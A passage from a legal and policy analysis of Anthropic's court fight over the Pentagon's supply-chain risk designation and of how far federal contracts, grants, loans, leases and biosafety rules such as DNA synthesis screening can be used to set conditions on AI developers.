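That reading depends on the words "or otherwise manipulate". The majority accepted the government's view that a person can manipulate a product without any hostile purpose, as when someone manipulates a doorknob. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented on this point. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces her argument that "manipulate" fits its context better if it means deliberate subversion by deception. She concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment question.

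Congress chose broader language in 2018 than in 2010, which supports the majority's reading. But nearly every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulating a product to "deny" its use, an agency could consider excluding almost any of them, provided it also found that the risk was significant and that no milder remedy was available. The industry association CCIA gave contractors a similar warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

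Katsas also rejected the due process claim. The statute lets an agency act first and give notice later in urgent national security cases, and he found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond. Whether the Pentagon acted promptly is arguable, because according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed, one document setting out the determination reached the company on March 19, sixteen days after the date on it.

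Katsas saw a real danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and another that an unrestricted one might invent targets. His conclusion rested on who should choose between those dangers, and he left that choice to the president and the secretary.

### The disagreement over retaliation

The courts split on the First Amendment because they disagreed about the cause of the harm to Anthropic, not because of the statutes. Both accepted that the government had harmed the company and that the Constitution protects its advocacy.

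Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning at length. He noted that the Pentagon kept expanding its business with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal caused the designation. He regarded Hegseth's insults as incidental to the contract dispute.

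Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Pentagon had also worked within the two limits for years, given Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody there mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

The timing doesn't show whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its refusal or for its public criticism, because Amodei delivered his final refusal and his most prominent criticism in a single statement. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop as well, or why a boot maker could not buy it. Lin was reviewing all of those measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The refusal may well have led to the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's publicity to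 much of the rest.

The courts also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin made the government show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

### Continued interest in Mythos

The government was trying to use Anthropic's newest model while defending the designations in court. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, along with a program that gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways of working together.

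Around the same time, according to news reports Lin cited, OMB was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, whose section 4713 exclusion was then in force.

Lin thought this was inconsistent with any real fear that Anthropic was a saboteur, and the government gave her no evidence to explain it. Officials might accept some risk from a supplier they distrust if its model is unusually good at finding security flaws, especially for work that does not involve weapons. But making such exceptions means weighing risks against benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that nothing milder than exclusion would be enough.

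### Where the case stood in December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, however. As of early December, the court did not appear to have decided on the request. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had delayed the effect of its September ruling. The delay probably changes little, because no court ever suspended the exclusion that the panel upheld.

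In the California case, the government had appealed the preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear from public reports whether the government has also appealed Lin's final judgment.

Civilian agencies can use Claude for now. After the March injunction, the administration removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using it, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. GSA's November 25 price list still included a discount for agencies on Anthropic's models.

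The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Contractors can use Claude for commercial customers and civilian agencies, but it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when they use it as a general tool. The law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the Justice Department told the California court a contractor could use an ordinary Claude license to write software for a Pentagon system. That assurance concerned section 3252, but the exclusion survives under section 4713, so a cautious contractor would want the assurance repeated for that statute.

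### How much leverage the Pentagon had

Anthropic has kept the two limits it regarded as essential, despite the designation, the threat to its private customers, and the loss of the Pentagon's business. But before the talks broke down, it had agreed to give up most of its other restrictions on military use, apparently because of the Pentagon's buying power.

Other developers saw the government punish Anthropic for refusing. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement, though it is unclear how much the punishment influenced that decision. Hegseth had already claimed on February 24 that no other vendor shared Anthropic's concerns. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology. A developer negotiating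 today would also know that a court blocked the harshest measures within a month, and that the Pentagon has so far kept its power to exclude a supplier from its own work.

The government's threats were weaker because it needed the product. Hegseth wanted six more months of service from a company he was calling a danger, and his under secretary was still trying to reach a deal the day after the designation.

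A smaller developer, or one less committed to the principle, might have given in. Nobody knows whether even Anthropic could have survived the full boycott, because the ban was in force for less than a month. The terms were also unusual, since most federal conditions are far easier for a developer to accept.

The public knows about this case only because Anthropic refused openly and then sued. A developer that quietly drops a restriction to keep a contract leaves no court record, so judging federal leverage by public disputes alone probably underestimates it.

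## How far the law lets conditions reach

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and set terms for what it buys. Even Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The law is less settled when a term covers the rest of a company's business, such as how it tests models that no agency uses. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a term like that, and Congress cannot impose one that violates the First Amendment.

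### The government's freedom as a buyer

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled against steel companies that had sued to block minimum wages the labor secretary set for government suppliers. The Court held that nobody has a legal right to sell to the government, and that the government can "determine those with whom it will deal" much as a private buyer can.

Congress had required the wages in that case, so the Court did not have to decide what a president may demand without Congress. Burrows and Manuel (2012), in *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, report that some commentators think later judges overlooked this. Congress has since limited agencies' freedom through the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which generally requires open competition. A company that thinks an unnecessary term has shut it out can file a protest.

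Judges often add that contracting is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a term can sell to someone else. Many contractors have little real choice, because losing federal work could ruin them. Anthropic has much more choice, because it depends little on direct federal sales. The argument that contracting is voluntary is therefore strongest for the developers that federal money influences least.

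### The 1949 procurement statute

Presidents usually base contract conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Congress wanted an "economical and efficient system" for buying and let the president set policies he "considers necessary" to carry out the act. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022), by researchers at George Mason University, counted 35 executive orders based on the act between 1993 and March 2022 and found that presidents were using it more often and more broadly.

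The D.C. Circuit read the act broadly in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had told agencies to make contractors follow wage and price standards that were voluntary for everyone else. The court upheld his order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the standards and economical purchasing. It reasoned that the standards might make some contracts more expensive at first, but lower inflation would save the government money later. As Burrows and Manuel point out, the order covered all of a contractor's wages and prices, including those for private customers. That makes *Kahn* the best precedent for a condition on models that a developer sells to the public.

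The majority denied that it was giving the president a "blank check". In a footnote, it suggested that barring companies from contracts for three years for willfully breaking labor law might raise serious legal problems. The dissent thought the majority had already gone too far, because its reasoning would let a president pursue almost any economic goal by predicting that it would eventually save the government money.

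In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. Congress had debated a similar ban for all employers and failed to pass it, and federal labor law protected an employer's right to hire permanent replacements. The court held that Clinton could not use contracts to take away a right that another federal statute protected. It reached this result without finding that his order lacked a link to economical purchasing.

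In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the D.C. Circuit explained that Clinton's order in *Reich* had been regulatory because it disqualified companies for conduct "unrelated to any work they were doing for the Government". This distinction comes from labor law, so it doesn't directly limit the Procurement Act, but an AI developer would probably use the same reasoning to challenge a rule on its commercial models.

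Courts have accepted some fairly speculative links between contract conditions and the government's purchasing needs. In 2009 a federal judge in Maryland upheld President Bush's order that contractors use E-Verify, a government system that checks whether employees may work in the United States. The resulting contract clause covers nearly all of a contractor's new hires, including those who never work on a federal contract. Bush had reasoned that companies with strict checks were less likely to face immigration enforcement and so were more dependable suppliers. The judge required this explanation to be "reasonable and rational" but did not require evidence that it was true.

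The link is harder to establish for a company without a federal contract. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to apply affirmative action duties to insurers that sold policies to federal contractors. An AI developer that sells through an integrator is closer to the government's work than those insurers were, because federal staff use its product. The developer could still cite the case to challenge a condition on its other business.

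### The vaccine mandate and the split between courts

In September 2021 President Biden used the act to require COVID-19 vaccination for employees who worked on a federal contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. Three appeals courts ruled against him.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, read the act as letting a president direct officials as they carry out its specific provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. The court said that agencies' "bare authority to set contract specifications and terms" did not show that Congress had contemplated a general power to require vaccination (quoted in Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President's Authority*). The Sixth Circuit called the scope of the vaccine mandate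 for federal contractors "stunning", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). The Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive decisions of great economic or political importance.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* in April 2023. Biden revoked it the next month, and the court then vacated its opinion because the case was moot.

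Appeals courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Tenth Circuit upheld it, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024). A Fifth Circuit panel upheld it in *Texas v. Trump* in February 2025, then vacated its opinion after President Trump repealed the wage order that March.

The most recent appeals ruling is the Eleventh Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026). Biden had required union labor agreements on federal construction projects worth at least $35 million. Trump kept the requirement and his lawyers defended it in court, which surprised construction groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eleventh Cir. to Weigh Trump Defense of Biden Project Labor Rule* (2025).

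The court declined to block the union requirement in April 2026. It gave the president substantial discretion to decide what is necessary under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project Labor Agreements and Executive Order 14063* (2026). The majority said the court's vaccine ruling "did not adopt a definitive interpretation" of the act, as quoted in *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. It rejected a major questions argument partly because it found that the government was acting as a buyer, not a regulator. The union requirement covers only projects the government pays for, so the decision gives less support to conditions on a contractor's other products.

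| Court and year | Condition | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Wage and price standards | Upheld | Stands |
| D.C. Circuit, 1996 | No permanent replacement of strikers | Struck down | Stands |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Likely unlawful | Stands, but the 2026 panel read it narrowly |
| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccination | Likely unlawful | Stands |
| Sixth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Likely unlawful | Stands |
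| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccination | Upheld | Vacated |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Likely lawful | Stands |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Beyond the president's authority | Unclear since the wage order's repeal |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | $15 minimum wage | Upheld | Vacated |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | Union labor agreements | Likely lawful | Builders asked for a rehearing in June 2026 |

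The Supreme Court has never decided how much power the act gives a president, so the outcome could depend on where a developer sues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. In *Su*, that court rejected the nexus test and held that the act's statement of purpose does not itself give the president any power. Notice & Comment's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed* calls the D.C. Circuit's test "impossibly forgiving", though its author works for a group that represents a challenger to the wage order.

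The *Su* majority also held that an agency must justify its rules even when following a presidential order, and it faulted the Labor Department for failing to consider alternatives. A developer in California might therefore defeat a badly explained rule without proving that the president lacked authority. The Eleventh Circuit was much more lenient in 2026, reasoning that agencies cannot disregard a president's lawful directives.

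### Conditions on speech

Congress once required groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down this condition for American groups. A group that had adopted the policy to get the money could not credibly express a different view in its privately funded work. The Court held that Congress may define what a program pays for but may not use the money to control speech "outside the contours of the program itself", a limit lawyers call the unconstitutional conditions doctrine.

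In an earlier case, *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a rule that barred family-planning projects from using federal funds to counsel patients about abortion, because the organizations running the projects could still offer that counseling separately with their own money. The federal neutrality terms for AI resemble that rule, since they cover only models that agencies buy. If an agency also required a developer to make its consumer chatbot neutral, the developer could argue that this requirement was more like the condition on prostitution.

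It isn't clear how much of a developer's work counts as speech. TechNet's brief for Anthropic, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), calls Claude an "expressive product". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* argues that model weights may have less protection than other code because they are purely functional and unreadable to people. On that view, the government could more easily defend a rule on protecting weights from theft than one on what a model may say.

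### Retaliation against contractors

The First Amendment also protects contractors that criticize the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a trash hauler's contract after he publicly criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that he could sue for retaliation, even if the county could otherwise have ended the contract without a reason.

The contractor must show that speech on a matter of public concern was a substantial reason for the punishment, much the same test that Judge Lin applied to Anthropic. The government can still win by showing that its interest in efficient service outweighed the contractor's interest in speaking. The Court left open whether a bidder with no existing government business has the same protection.

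*Umbehr* does not let a contractor reject a term and keep the contract. The two courts in Anthropic's cases disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for its speech or for its refusal. A developer could probably lose a contract for refusing a broad testing condition, but the government could not lawfully punish it for campaigning against the condition.

### Diversity certifications and grant terminations

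In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that trains women for construction jobs, challenged the order. That April a federal judge in Illinois stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification against the group. He relied on the *Alliance for Open Society* case because the certification covered all of the group's programs, including those that received no federal money. The government had also not explained which diversity programs it considered illegal.

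The Fourth Circuit disagreed in February 2026 and threw out a Maryland judge's injunction against the certification. It reasoned that the certification only required recipients to obey laws that already applied to them, and that nobody has a free-speech right to break those laws. A recipient could still sue if officials used the certification against a lawful program.

On this reasoning, a company-wide condition is easier to defend if it repeats an existing legal duty. No general federal law requires AI developers to test their models before release, so the government could not defend a testing condition this way.

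Much in the grant cases has depended on which court can hear them. In August 2025, in a dispute over health research, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to grant terminations generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order an agency to restore a grant.

The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a group of researchers in December, according to their *Motion for Reconsideration or Reconsideration En Banc* (2025). It suspended an injunction for those whose agencies had ended grants with form letters, but kept it for those who had lost grants because of the administration's opposition to diversity programs and whose claim relied on the First Amendment. A developer that wanted to keep its contract rather than just collect damages would have a similar reason to bring a constitutional claim.

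Some disputes end without a useful precedent. Two unions challenged federal funding cuts at Columbia University in *American Association of University Professors v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 2026, the Second Circuit dismissed their appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's decision.

### Conditions on the model an agency buys

The analysis below applies these rules to four hypothetical terms. No court has ruled on any of them, so the conclusions are not settled law.

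Agencies can set security requirements for the products they buy without an order from the president, so an agency could require a developer to secure the model it delivers. If a president did order all agencies to include this requirement, it would have an obvious link to efficient purchasing, since a compromised model could disrupt an agency's work. A legal challenge to the requirement as a whole would very probably fail.

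A bidder might still defeat a particular version of the term. Federal law favors ordinary commercial products and terms, so an agency might have to explain why it needed protections that no private customer buys. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures* reports that builders won similar challenges to dozens of specific labor agreements in the Court of Federal Claims, although the order requiring them survived.

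The agency could probably also require protection for copies of the same model on the developer's own servers. A thief who obtained one of those copies could study it for weaknesses to exploit in the agency's system. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to write security rules of this kind. A similar statute for civilian agencies would largely settle arguments about their authority and about commercial terms.

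An agency could use much the same authority to test the model before delivery. Buyers often test products before accepting them, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks courts would probably uphold an order requiring safety conditions in all federal AI contracts.

A legal challenge would probably focus on what the tests cover. A benefits office can easily justify testing a model's accuracy or its resistance to hackers. It would have more trouble justifying a test of whether the model could help someone design a pathogen, since its staff would never ask for that kind of help. The office could argue that a developer may have to withdraw a dangerous model suddenly, leaving the office without a tool it relies on. Congress could settle the matter by specifying the tests and who runs them, and it could give developers a right to contest the results.

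### Testing every model a company releases

A president who wanted contractors to test every model they release would rely on the Procurement Act, and especially on *Kahn*. The president could argue that careful developers are more dependable suppliers, as Bush argued about contractors that use E-Verify. The president could also argue that a developer's models often share code, training data and staff, so a failure in one may indicate problems in the model an agency uses.

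The developer would answer that the term regulates its private business, and cite *Allbaugh* and the vaccine rulings. *Reich* would help the developer less, because no federal statute gives developers a right to release untested models. The D.C. Circuit might well uphold the term under its lenient test. The Sixth Circuit probably would not, and neither would the Ninth if *Su* is still good law.

A duty to run tests and report the results is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a duty to get official approval before each release, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. A developer would first have to persuade the court that releasing a model is a form of speech.

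The Institute for Law & AI suggested a more ambitious version, in which contractors could not release large models until the models were certified as safe. Contractors might also have to avoid doing business with companies that did not follow the same rules. The institute called this extension "novel and aggressive" but thought it would likely survive a court challenge. That now looks optimistic, because the institute wrote while Biden's AI order was still in force and a court has since struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, though the government had no statute to support that ban.

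If Congress required contractors to test all their models, the objection that the president lacked authority would no longer apply. The free-speech objection would remain, because Congress wrote the condition that the Supreme Court struck down in 2013. Congress could also require testing by every developer, whether or not it had a federal contract.

### Limiting models the government never buys

A limit on training models the developer never sells to the government would be the hardest of the four terms to defend. To satisfy even the D.C. Circuit's test, the president would have to argue that an accident with such a model could disrupt a federal supplier or raise the government's costs. The court accepted a similarly indirect argument about inflation in *Kahn*, but inflation affects the price of almost everything the government buys.

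A developer would also have a good argument under the major questions doctrine, because the president would be using contracts to decide how fast companies may develop a technology of great economic importance. The strength of its free-speech argument would depend on what the condition restricts. A cap on training computing power mainly regulates conduct, while a rule on which political views a model may learn comes much closer to regulating speech.

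A statute would make the biggest difference. Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to limit training by every developer. Courts would then have no reason to ask whether the limits served economical purchasing, though they could still consider a free-speech claim.

Without a new statute, a president would probably do better to rely on other powers. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the Defense Production Act and export controls ahead of funding conditions as ways to oversee frontier AI. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their training and safety tests, whether or not they sold anything to the government.

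Congress can also limit what a president may demand from contractors. In 2011 the Obama administration drafted an order that would have required contractors to disclose certain political contributions. Burrows and Manuel report that Congress responded with laws that barred defense agencies from requiring the disclosures and barred other agencies from spending money to collect them from bidders.

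## Research grants and other federal support

The government also attaches conditions to support other than purchases, such as research grants, loans, land leases and access to its laboratories. Biologists have worked under funding conditions for decades, and their field offers the best evidence on whether such conditions change the behavior of people who don't take the money.

### How grant terms work

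An agency normally awards a research grant to an institution, such as a university, which then has to answer for what its researchers do.

The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern an award: the statute that created the program, then federal regulations, then the agency's own guidance and the terms of the grant agreement. OMB's Uniform Guidance does roughly for grants what the FAR does for contracts. An agency can add a condition to future grants by changing its standard terms, as long as it stays within the statute and the constitutional limits on funding conditions.

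Agencies have had less freedom to end a grant than a contract. The Uniform Guidance lets an agency terminate an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", but only as far as the law permits. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add termination for convenience to their discretionary grants, according to Inside Government Contracts' *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) interprets the order as an admission that most existing agreements did not give the government this power.

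In May 2026 OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a rule that would go further. It would let an agency suspend or terminate an award whenever the agency decided this was in its interest, and senior political appointees would check applications against the president's priorities. Future OMB amendments would also apply automatically to all the participating agencies. If the final rule kept this provision, OMB could add an AI condition to grants across the government with a single amendment. OMB planned to finish the rule by October 1.

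### Why grants mostly miss frontier developers

Universities spent about $60 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey. That was more than half of their research spending, and it covered every field from medicine to astronomy. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was expected to raise more than that $60 billion.

Grants specifically for AI are much smaller. In July 2025 the National Science Foundation and its partners announced $100 million for a group of university-led AI research institutes. The main federal programs that reserve research money for small businesses accept only companies with 500 or fewer employees, which also rules out the largest developers.

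A university laboratory that loses its grants may have to close, whereas a frontier developer can get money from investors and customers. Threatening to withdraw a grant therefore gives the government a lot of power over academic AI research but very little over the companies that train the largest models. But the government can also use grants to influence a grantee's suppliers, as it has done in biology.

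### Rules on risky experiments

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, makes compliance with its biosafety rules a condition of its awards. The current rules apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending them to other biological hazards, including natural pathogens and toxins (NIH, 2026).

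A separate set of policies covering experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous also depended on federal funding. A company that paid for such an experiment itself could largely ignore them, although other laws still restricted its access to certain pathogens and toxins.

Trump tried to address this gap in his May 5, 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He gave his science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal money. If the strategy needed powers that the government lacked, officials had to draft a legislative proposal.

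The president could act much faster on federally funded work. Two days after the order, NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It also planned to suspend existing funding, according to CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The permanent policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. An institution that takes any federal life sciences money must also assess its privately funded research in this area. Every year it must tell its main funding agency about any work that is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function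 research, so the government gets information about projects it doesn't fund.

The policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions with no federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight. It warned that failing to do so may affect their ability to get grants or contracts later, but this matters only to institutions that might want them. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a statute, and an interagency working group will explore the options. The strategy for private research had been due more than eight months earlier.

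An agency may hold an institution responsible for one researcher's violation, revoke its funding, and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to payment, which makes a False Claims Act case easier to bring. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance, so they have not yet built a record of enforcing the new terms.

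The policy barely covers AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that can design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. Otherwise, a federally funded group could train a model to design viruses and would face restrictions only once a proposal included plans to make one.

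### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Some suppliers began doing this in the late 2000s because they worried about misuse and their reputations, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

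The federal government issued its first guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and left it voluntary, even for grantees. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2015 report that nevertheless found widespread compliance. The report also suggested requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. These researchers bought so much DNA that the requirement would give suppliers a strong reason to comply.

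The Biden administration adopted this idea in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which came out of Biden's 2023 order on AI. From April 26, 2025, researchers using federal money had to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. A supplier could legally ignore the framework but would lose access to much of its market.

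The buying rule had been in effect for nine days when Trump's May 2025 order called for a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued the new policy 18 months later, on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security.

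The new policy replaces much of the suppliers' self-certification with government checks. NIST will set standards for screening tools and test them. Suppliers must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, through an approved tool. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs that an approved tool has not authorized. Federal grantees can buy only from suppliers that meet these requirements, and they can lose their funding for a violation.

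The policy does not cover private buyers. NTI notes that the policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but cannot compel them to. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private laboratories has little reason to pay for screening.

Experts also see weaknesses in what the policy does cover. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science). Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

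### Whether other companies complied

Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol before the government had finished even its voluntary guidance. This is good evidence that responsible companies will screen without a federal requirement, but it also means that funding conditions did not cause most of the screening that exists.

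*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an example of federal money changing a supplier's behavior. IFP spoke to a German company that had started using a premium screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. IFP does not say how many other companies did the same.

ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports an expert estimate that 20 percent of DNA orders still go unscreened. IFP says its researchers received a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome from a supplier that shipped it to a coworking office without asking any questions. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, the head of one DNA company admits that the consortium's system depends largely on trust.

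IFP modeled an attacker who tries different suppliers and found that screening barely helps when only a small share of them do it, because the attacker can go to another supplier. In the model, the benefits rise quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen. IFP wants more than 80 percent to screen and thinks voluntary adoption will not reach that level.

The new policy could also make it easier to find suppliers that are not approved. The government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Grantees need the list to know where they can buy, and suppliers gain business by being on it. IFP had warned months earlier that such a public list would show attackers which companies to try instead. A law covering every supplier would avoid this problem, at least within the United States.

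Many suppliers want a law requiring screening because they compete with companies that save money by not screening. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which scientists, technology executives and former officials, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for mandatory screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, but in November NTI was still urging lawmakers to combine and pass them.

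An AI version of the DNA rule would let researchers spend grant money only on models whose developers had passed certain safety tests. Like the DNA rule, it would influence suppliers through their customers. Federally funded researchers buy most of the synthetic DNA in the United States, but they make up a far smaller share of the customers for ChatGPT or Claude, so a developer could refuse the tests and lose very little business.

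### National laboratories

Access to government data and scientists may be more valuable to developers than a research grant. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, many of them from private companies. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

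The Genesis order requires the department to vet outside users and to set strict cybersecurity and data-handling standards for partners that use its data, models or computers. Partners must also comply with classification and export-control rules. These security conditions protect what the government shares, but the order does not require developers to test their commercial models for dangerous capabilities or to secure the weights of models they train elsewhere.

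The department could ask for more, but computing time alone would not give it much leverage. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI, while xAI had roughly 200,000 in Memphis by mid-2025. Developers can't easily buy the laboratories' experimental data or their knowledge of nuclear weapons, so they would find it harder to refuse conditions on access to those. The government also needs the developers' models for the program, which limits how much it can demand.

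### Land and power for data centers

The Biden administration came closest to making AI safety a condition of using federal land. On January 14, 2025, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for large AI data centers. Companies that built on these sites would have had to meet security standards and help evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there. These conditions would have applied directly to a developer's training work, even if no agency bought the resulting model.

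Trump revoked the order that July, before any data center could have been built under it. His replacement order speeds up permits for large data centers and opens federal land to them, but does not require model testing. The Energy Department chose sites in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. The department could still write security or testing terms into individual leases, because a landlord can set conditions that the order doesn't mention.

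A developer that disliked those terms could build on private land, as most have done. Federal sites would be worth more to a developer if they came with electricity it couldn't get elsewhere for several years. A lease lasts much longer than most software contracts, and a company can't move a data center to avoid a new condition. The government would therefore have the most bargaining power before construction began.

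Another order, from December 2025, threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome, but it does not target developers.

### Loans and guarantees

Federal credit could matter more than grants because developers and their partners borrow so much to build data centers. A federal guarantee that cut the interest rate on $10 billion of debt by one percentage point would save the borrower $100 million a year, which equals the most Anthropic could have received annually under its Pentagon award.

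Trump's July 2025 order on data centers directed the Commerce Department to offer financial support that could include loans and guarantees, but did not make safety tests a condition. His August order on grants also covers loans and guarantees, according to McDermott's *The Trump administration’s new EO on Federal grantmaking*, but it focuses on whether awards fit the president's priorities.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets a president offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments to expand industries needed for national defense. The Institute for Law & AI suggests attaching conditions to this support that would help the government track or license frontier AI. The president would first have to find that the product was essential to national defense and that this kind of support was the most cost-effective way to get it. The amount of money available would also limit the government's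 influence.

Semiconductor subsidies show that conditions on large awards can affect the rest of a company's business. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, companies that accept money for American chip factories must generally agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. Intel and TSMC took billions of dollars on those terms, which cover factories that the government did not pay for. Congress wrote that condition into the statute, so the companies could not argue that a president had created it on his own.

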